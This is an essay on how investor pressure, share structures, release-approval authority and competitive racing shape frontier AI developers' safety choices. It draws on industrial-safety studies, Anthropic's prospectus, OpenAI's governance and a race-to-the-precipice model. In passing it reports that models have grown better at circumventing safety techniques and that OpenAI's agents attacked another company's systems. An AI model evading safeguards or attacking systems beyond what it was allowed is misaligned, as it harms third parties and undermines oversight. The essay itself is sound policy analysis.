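In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal, according to BYU (Brigham Young University). Each 10% deviation from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This fits the result on profit forecasts better than it fits Rose's. An airline just short of its goal can still reach it by hurrying, while one far below may have given up.

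### What changes when the owners change

The most worrying result for AI developers comes from coal mining. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed American mines that were bought by listed companies or became listed through a share sale. Violations connected with low-probability accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the average. Output per hour rose by 13.2%, worth about $3.19 million a year to the average mine. The listed companies added risks that were unlikely to cause harm in any given year, and did so when coal prices were falling and managers had most to prove. Gilje and Wittry found no evidence of general recklessness.

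In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that listed companies have fewer injuries than comparable private ones. They attribute this to scrutiny by journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies. The two results are compatible if scrutiny reduces harms that people can see. Reporters can count injuries, but they can't easily tell when a mine has become slightly more likely to explode. The most serious risks at an AI developer are also changes in the chance of a disaster, which are hard to see from outside.

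Private-equity buyouts provide the best evidence that financial pressure doesn't always harm safety. In a buyout, investors take over a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell it later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched 13,452 workplaces to 244 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with similar workplaces in the same industries. Annual injuries per employee fell by between 11.1% and 15.0% from their earlier level, although the findings on debt would suggest a rise. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the fall probably wasn't just a change in reporting.

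Debt still seemed to limit the improvement, since injuries fell less after the most heavily indebted buyouts, but other changes apparently outweighed it. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout. Escaping quarterly scrutiny may have helped, although Cohn and colleagues call this speculative.

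Demanding investors can therefore improve safety if they monitor it and gain from it. The private-equity owners did gain, since companies whose injuries fell further were more likely to go public, typically the most profitable way for owners to sell. An investor who expects to hold an AI company's shares for five years has much less to gain from preventing a disaster that might happen ten years from now.

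### Where the developers' money comes from

Venture investors financed OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years, and they finance Moonshot AI. Such investors can lose only what they put in, even if an accident does far more damage to the public, but their possible gain has no fixed limit. A gamble can therefore attract them even when it is bad for society as a whole.

Some investors are also suppliers. Google owns part of Anthropic, competes with it through Google DeepMind, and sells it computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business. Microsoft similarly owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power. When a developer trains larger models, a supplier that owns shares in it gains from both the sales and the value of its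 stake. But a developer that has signed a long contract has to pay even if it pauses training, so the financial pressure falls mostly on the developer.

OpenAI has postponed its listing, so outsiders know less about its margins and commitments than about Anthropic's. It still needs to raise money for computing, even though it is a public benefit corporation controlled by a foundation.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams have richer parent companies. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising and can use it to pay for AI research. Alphabet doesn't publish separate results for Google DeepMind, so analysts can't forecast the laboratory's quarterly profit. Any effect like the one in the injury data would reach the laboratory through Alphabet's internal targets. Meta's shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote Zuckerberg, so he is free to spend heavily on safety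 or on getting ahead of competitors.

xAI's owner, SpaceX, has public investors too. Its share sale was the largest in history until Anthropic's, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Musk's control gives him much the same freedom as Zuckerberg has. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba has the position of a listed parent, while the hedge fund behind DeepSeek could pay for research without venture investors. In all these companies, money from a parent or founder weakens one source of pressure and makes the priorities of one or two people more important.

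### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed account of a frontier developer's finances. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

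Anthropic gave two main causes for its operating loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore poor evidence that the business is in trouble. The same is true of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes mainly to an accounting revaluation of notes as Anthropic's share price rose.

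The long-term commitments are a more serious source of pressure. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Not all of this would count as debt in the accounts, but as with debt, Anthropic owes the payments even if it decides to sell less. The comparison is loose, because a company can use computing for safety tests and may be able to resell what it doesn't need.

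The company also has a lot of cash. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand at the October filing. If the commitments fell due evenly over twenty years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, and the cash would cover them for almost three years with no revenue. They may well not fall due evenly, and the company has salaries and other bills to pay. Even so, Anthropic could afford to delay a model by a quarter, but a halt of several years would be much harder to afford.

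The share sale added to that cash. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company offered 801 million new shares and existing holders offered another 24 million, at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The new shares would bring in between $56 billion and $62 billion before fees. Trading began on the Nasdaq that month. Anthropic now has public shareholders and will have analysts' forecasts to meet. Other companies have taken more risks with safety under these conditions.

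Anthropic sets out its duties as a public benefit corporation on the first page of its prospectus and gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", so buyers had fair warning that profit was not its only aim. This legal form makes it harder for a shareholder to argue that a costly delay breaches the directors' duty, but it does not require directors to delay anything. Strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares, so their influence depends largely on contracts.

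The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is unusually frank. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that some people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In another amendment eight days later, it said it had met that definition.

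These warnings are less informative than they look, because a company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself from shareholder lawsuits. A growth-led company would therefore list them too. The length of the risk section is no guide either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. But the second-longest in the comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company.

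Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, makes the opposite criticism. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, investors have bought shares without a clear idea of what caution might cost them, and may object more strongly when they lose money because of it. A sentence stating how much revenue the company would give up, and in what circumstances, would have been stronger evidence than even a long discussion of extinction.

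### Shares, tender offers and pledges

Unlike a bonus for a particular task, a researcher's existing shares gain the same amount from a rise in the company's value whether she spent the week on capability or safety. In that respect they are closer to a flat salary than to the $100 and $60 rates. But the share price probably responds faster to revenue than to safety work, and managers may award new shares for output they can measure.

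The more of a company someone owns, the more they lose if a delay lowers its value. If a delay would reduce a company's value by $10 billion, an engineer who owns 0.001% of it would lose $100,000, but she probably can't decide the matter alone. An executive who owns 1% would lose $100 million and may have the final say.

Options encourage more risk than shares. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and its holder can choose not to use it if the price falls. For example, an employee might hold an option to buy at $50 when the share price is also $50. Suppose a risky launch is equally likely to move the price to $90 or $10, while waiting would leave it unchanged. The average share price is $50 either way, but the option is worth nothing if the company waits and $20 on average if it launches, because it pays $40 in the good case and nothing in the bad one.

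The American accounting rule SFAS 123(R) required companies to count stock options as an expense. *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020) reports that workplace misconduct became less frequent and less severe after the rule led companies to cut back on options for chief executives. O'Sullivan, Veeraraghavan and Zolotoy (2025) used the same rule to study options for ordinary employees and found that those options lowered injury rates, apparently because staff stayed longer and cooperated more.

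The two results may both be right, because a chief executive who takes risks with factory safety isn't the one exposed to the danger, whereas ordinary employees who cooperate on safety protect themselves. Staff at an AI developer are in some ways more like the executive, since a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers will mostly hurt people outside the company. The finding on ordinary employees gives some reason to expect shares to keep experienced safety researchers in their jobs, but much less reason to expect them to make anyone more careful about harm to the public.

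Unlisted companies often let staff sell some of their shares to investors in a tender offer, at a set price and date. An employee who expects to sell next month has a reason to keep bad news quiet until then. Once she has sold, she may have enough money to resign on principle or to object without worrying about her mortgage. After a listing, staff can watch the share price every day, though companies commonly bar them from selling for the first few months.

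Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares to charity, and the company matches their donations. It recorded a $2.0 billion charge for the programme in a single quarter. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the result as enormous riches for non-profits at shareholders' expense. The programme is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders and staff care about more than getting rich. A growth-led company could use a similar programme to attract idealistic recruits, but it would be an expensive way to do so.

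A pledge to donate shares is weaker evidence about safety decisions. Someone who has pledged half of a $10 million holding has only $5 million of personal wealth at stake, but a 10% fall in the share price still costs the chosen charities $500,000. If she believes the money would save lives, she may care about that loss more than her own. The pledge changes who benefits from a high share price but does not make the price less important. If the money goes to organisations that study AI safety, it could also give some of the company's potential critics a financial stake in its success.

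### Whether customers reward safety

Developers can reply that safety and revenue go together, because large businesses won't buy a model they don't trust. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had each brought in more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. These figures show that businesses want the product, but not whether safety is the reason.

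Airlines raise a problem for the reply. Passengers care about safety, but Savage observes in a chapter on the economics of air travel that airlines rarely compete on it openly. Savage argues that market failures leave the main airlines offering much the same level of safety, when in theory they should offer different levels at different prices. One likely failure is that an airline knows more about its own safety than passengers do, a problem that Rose also raises. A bank choosing an AI model has a similar difficulty. It can test whether the model leaks account details, but it can't easily check whether the developer ignored a warning about biological weapons.

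Customers can affect safety decisions when they can check a supplier's record and refuse to buy. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker at companies with many government contracts. Customers can also punish a supplier for restraint. In February 2026, President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

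The reply therefore holds for faults that customers can detect and that would hurt them, such as leaks and unreliable answers. It doesn't hold for rare harms to other people unless independent testers make a developer's record visible and large buyers agree to act on it.

### Whether ample capital removes the pressure

Another reply is that a company with plenty of money can be patient. The injury studies partly support this, since extra cash flow reduced injuries and financially weak airlines had more accidents. But Cohn and Wardlaw also found that the link between a company's cash reserves and its injuries disappeared once they compared each workplace with itself over time, so large reserves alone may do little to improve safety.

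Mining provides the clearest test because a rise in metal prices gives a mine more cash, which it could spend on safety, but also makes each hour of production more valuable, so stopping for safety becomes more expensive. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated these two effects in American metal mines. Injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when a price rise made production more valuable, but injuries fell when mines gained only cash. In a boom, the higher value of production evidently affected safety more than the extra cash did.

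Frontier developers are in such a boom. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $106 million a week a year earlier. If a three-week delay to a new model cost it a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, the loss would have been about $32 million in 2025 and about $390 million in 2026. The company's reserves can cover the larger loss, but a manager proposing the delay would still have to ask the company to give up $390 million. Alphabet and Meta can absorb such losses more easily than most companies, but their managers face the same calculation whenever a new model would bring in revenue.

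Anthropic had well over $100 billion available in its third quarter, but it was short of time and paid significantly more for short-term computing than it would have under multi-year contracts. A company focused on safety might do that to run more tests before a release, while one focused on growth might do it to serve customers who would otherwise go elsewhere. How Anthropic divided that computing between testing and serving customers would be better evidence of its priorities than the size of its reserves.

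## Checking who can delay or stop a release

A company that can afford to delay a release also needs someone with the authority to delay it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive whose safety team wants more testing, whose sales staff want the release and whose finance chief sees a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests asking three questions about any developer: who has the authority to stop a release, whether there is money to sustain the delay, and what happens to someone who bypasses the rule.

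A useful answer about authority states what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can overrule the decision. Sharma wants anyone who overrules a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later. Before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay and how the delay would affect cash, forecasts and staff pay. If someone bypasses a release rule, Sharma asks for a prompt report to a board committee, a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences for that person.

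A company that puts growth first could also write good answers to all three questions. Those answers are better evidence when the people who can stop a release gain nothing if it goes ahead.

### Anthropic's trust and share classes

As directors of a public benefit corporation, Anthropic's board members must balance profit against public purpose, but the law doesn't set how much weight each gets. They are therefore as free to approve a risky launch as an expensive delay. Who chooses the directors matters more, and that depends on the five classes of share listed on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus.

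| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
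| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four, although one of them needs additional approval. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

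One of the trust's five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to lobby before an appointment, but it doesn't give the committee a veto.

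These trustees have no obvious reason to favour a launch. Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four is mainly known for work on AI. They would probably depend on experts in a dispute over whether a test result is alarming, and many of the best-informed experts work for Anthropic.

The trust also has no general power to stop a launch. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If the chief executive wanted to release a model and the trustees objected, they would have to either persuade the board to intervene or replace enough directors before the launch.

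The trust had the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board but did not have one in early October 2026, shortly before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on a launch.

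Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, but strategic partners have no votes, so they would have to apply any pressure through their contracts. AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy Anthropic shares as its chips reached certain delivery and deployment milestones, so a long pause that slowed deployment could also delay AMD's investment. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

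### How the founders, staff or investors could override the trust

Before the listing, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus in late October. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if they act with the employees.

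The trust is therefore a stronger check on a chief executive if he has lost the confidence of his co-founders or staff. Dario Amodei can't cast the founders' vote alone. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shares. But the seven founders have worked together for years, and staff who own shares may well side with them in a dispute over an expensive delay.

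The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust would then keep its majority, and Class A shareholders would elect the other three directors. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their directors at once.

Outside investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement, but few could qualify. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before the lawsuit and throughout it. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares, and those Anthropic has put into its own Public Benefit Fund, make up roughly a third of the company. At the valuation Anthropic expected, about $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the remaining shares would be worth about $100 billion, or somewhat less excluding other partners' non-voting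 shares. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but a small shareholder who thinks the trustees are neglecting their duties has to rely on one of them.

The founders' control is weak evidence that Anthropic is safety-led, because founders who care only about growth also like to keep control. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Giving a board majority to people with no financial stake is stronger evidence, because it is much rarer and means giving up something founders value. It would be stronger still if the founders and employees couldn't take that majority back.

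### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, an internal group that probes models for dangerous abilities, examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Sharma says the company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

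Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff prepare a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. Explicit approval of the report from both the board and the trust is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already pose.

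The trust therefore has a direct veto in one situation. Ordinarily, the decision starts with the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue as well as safety. He also has a large financial stake in the outcome. Like each of the other founders, he holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and has pledged to give away 80% of them.

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, left less to judgement. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company's commitments, quotes a passage under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. The commentary also reports a critic's claim that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Case-by-case judgement copes better with surprises than a rule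 with a fixed trigger, but it lets a company be swayed on launch day by considerations the rule would have excluded.

The procedure is clearer than the penalty for bypassing it. The board could dismiss a chief executive who released a model without a required approval, and the trust could replace directors who refused to act. California's Senate Bill 53 adds some outside enforcement. Sharma still wants to know how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and who makes sure that approvals come before the release.

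### What a 90-day delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17.0 billion. If a 90-day delay to an important model halved that growth for one quarter, while the existing models stayed on sale, the company would take in $20.9 billion instead of $24.9 billion, a loss of about $4.0 billion. At the 45% growth rate Mowshowitz gave before the final figures came out, the loss would be $3.8 billion. The last column below compares each loss with the $131 billion of cash Anthropic held before the listing.

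| Effect on the next quarter | Revenue | Lost revenue | Loss as a share of pre-listing cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 47% | $24.9 billion | None | None |
| Growth halves | $20.9 billion | $4.0 billion | 3% |
| Growth stops | $17.0 billion | $7.9 billion | 6% |
| Revenue falls by 10% | $15.3 billion | $9.6 billion | 7% |

Anthropic could pay for any of these delays from cash. The share sales in November then raised about $117 billion more after fees, although $12.5 billion of this replaced financing Google and AMD had already promised.

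The largest omission from this calculation is fixed bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. If the payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $17.4 billion over 90 days, more than four times the revenue lost when growth halves. It would owe this money with or without a delay, but a delay would leave it less revenue to pay with. Even if Anthropic sold nothing for 90 days, these payments would use only about 13% of its pre-listing cash. It would have other costs too, but it wouldn't run out of money, so it couldn't credibly refuse a delay on the grounds that it couldn't afford one.

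The cost of lost market position is harder to estimate. If growth returned to 47% a quarter after the delay, but from the lower starting point, the shortfall would total about $31 billion over four quarters. That is probably too high in one respect, because hardly any company grows that fast for another year, but it could be too low in another, because customers who moved to a competitor during the delay might never return. The estimate also excludes any fall in the share price. A 10% fall from a $1.5 trillion valuation would cost shareholders $150 billion on paper but would not reduce the company's cash.

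### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI has stricter formal rules than Anthropic in some respects. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance the two. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also order the company to hold back a model, even one that has met the company's own conditions for release.

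OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets some of those conditions. METR quotes the framework's rule that a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the scenarios of harm that these levels depend on.

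The weak point is the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics published a year after the agreement, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both. Two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. A director who has approved a sales target at one meeting may have to decide at another whether to stop the release of the model that would meet it. These directors already know what the company is doing, so they can act without waiting for a briefing. But the conditions rely on the Foundation to control the company, which is difficult when nine of its directors have to supervise themselves.

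California's terms required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, a director who served only the non-profit. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined Zico Kolter as the second Foundation-only director. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum. It also suggests that public relations was a motive, since the appointment followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems.

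The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but the choice of person is more informative. OpenAI had to appoint somebody, but it could have chosen a director who knew little about AI and asked few questions. Christiano's background makes him more likely to recognise an inadequate safety test and to object in terms other directors can't easily dismiss, although he has only one vote in eleven.

The committee also needs staff. In November 2025, a coalition of critics called Not For Private Gain doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do the committee's work. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, its fourth safety team to close in roughly two years. The closures alone don't prove that testing got worse, because a reorganisation can move people without ending their work. But they make it more important to know who now prepares the committee's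 evidence.

Personal investments can affect the independence of people who decide on a release. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court documents showing that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo, a director, owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. A pause might reduce OpenAI's need for such suppliers. This conflict is less direct than a bonus for launching a model, but an assessor should ask whether directors with such investments would take part in a decision about pausing.

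OpenAI does better on consequences than on independence. Two state attorneys general can enforce an agreement with the company, and California's is already investigating the July incident. Their jobs don't depend on OpenAI, and they aren't paid in its shares. OpenAI has also urged California's governor to strengthen Senate Bill 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms remain voluntary. The financial side is harder to judge because OpenAI has no prospectus like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't repeat the 90-day calculation with the same confidence.

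### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No outside trust or foundation chooses the leaders of the other three American developers. Their owners can easily pay for a 90-day delay. Their frameworks are more informative about when a release should stop than about who could stop one that the owners wanted.

Google DeepMind's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. METR found that the framework includes conditions for halting both deployment and development. But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management can set its budget and replace its leaders. Google DeepMind might decide on its own to stop a model, but it has no independent body to turn to if Alphabet disagrees.

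Meta commits in its framework to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. But Meta itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether its measures are enough. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who resisted him on either decision could lose their seat at the next election.

xAI's commitments are looser. METR found conditions for halting deployment in its framework but none for halting development, and xAI describes the document as covering procedures that it "may utilize". Musk has the last word, as Zuckerberg has at Meta.

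A company controlled by one person can sometimes delay a release more easily. Zuckerberg or Musk could postpone a model for a year and face little more than complaints from shareholders. But nobody inside Meta or xAI could force them to, so an assessment of either company depends heavily on what its founder has done when safety was expensive. There is even less to examine for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, none of which is on METR's list of published frameworks.

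### Whether untested powers count

Critics object that arrangements like Anthropic's and OpenAI's have never been tested against a determined management. In one of the nearest precedents, OpenAI's earlier non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way (Fortune, 2026). The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty, and the company's founders and employees have a formal way to overrule it without threatening to resign.

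Fortune's other precedent is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker with an independent board that its owner, Unilever, couldn't easily remove. The board's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory led seven American states to sell pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. The decision seriously hurt Unilever, which is evidence that such boards don't always give in. But Unilever later got round it by selling the Israeli business to a local company. An AI developer's management could try to get round a decision to block a release in a similar way, for instance by giving a few large customers access to the model and not calling it a release.

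A power to block a release can affect decisions even if no one uses it in public, which weakens the objection. A chief executive who expects the trust to refuse approval may never ask for it. But outsiders would also see no public refusals if the trustees approved everything. Minutes showing that a committee had sent a model back for more tests, against management's wishes, would distinguish the two cases.

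Until such records appear, routine duties offer a modest test. People who are slow to fill an empty seat are less likely to confront a chief executive over a launch worth billions. Anthropic's trust left a board seat vacant for months in 2026 while the company prepared for its listing, and had also been slow to replace trustees who left in 2023 and 2024. The board vacancy gave the chief executive the casting vote, so an active trust would have hurried to fill it, even though finding a good director takes time and the best candidates may have conflicts of interest.

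## Working out what competition does to safety

Anyone who can delay a release has to consider what competitors will do in the meantime. If a careful company expects a careless one to win, it may hurry too, and outsiders will then find it hard to tell the two apart. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, helps work out when this happens and what might prevent it.

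### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

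A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more ability counts compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, a weak team can't catch up just by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They begin with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it was going to win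 anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

and the teams choose complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams mean less safety because a team's own carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. In a crowded race it probably won't win, so cutting corners costs it less, while the boost to its chances stays the same.

Teams that know more about capabilities take more risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, meaning that a team values a rival's success at 0.5 and its own at 1. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a 40% chance of success, without being overtaken. To overtake, the runner-up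 would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for about a 20% chance of a success worth 1. Staying behind gives it a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5, which is just as good. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so a narrower lead makes the leader take more risk.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
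|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If *µ* is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

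Frontier developers are closest to the bottom row of the table, since each can judge roughly from benchmark scores how capable the others' released models are. Their leads are also narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But the race model has a single finish line, whereas a developer in second place still has customers and can try again with its next release. Every precaution in the race model also causes delay, although some real safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, have made products better.

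### Two companies and a prize of 100

A smaller game with invented numbers helps show what would change a company's choice. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be fast or careful. If they choose the same, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. Disaster follows 20% of the time when a fast company wins and 5% of the time when a careful one does. Both companies then lose *L*, whoever caused the disaster, and the winner still keeps the prize. If one company is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%.

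| Cost of a disaster to each company | Both careful | Both fast | Fast, against a careful rival | Careful, against a fast rival | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 50 − 0.05*L* | 50 − 0.2*L* | 80 − 0.17*L* | 20 − 0.17*L* | Depends on *L* |
| 100 | 45 | 30 | 63 | 3 | Both fast |
| 500 | 25 | −50 | −5 | −65 | Both careful or both fast |
| 2,000 | −50 | −350 | −260 | −320 | Both careful |

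When *L* is 100, a company whose rival takes care gets 63 by rushing and 45 by taking care. If the rival rushes, the company gets 30 by rushing and 3 by taking care. Each company therefore rushes whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up with 30 each when they could have had 45 each by taking care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to it.

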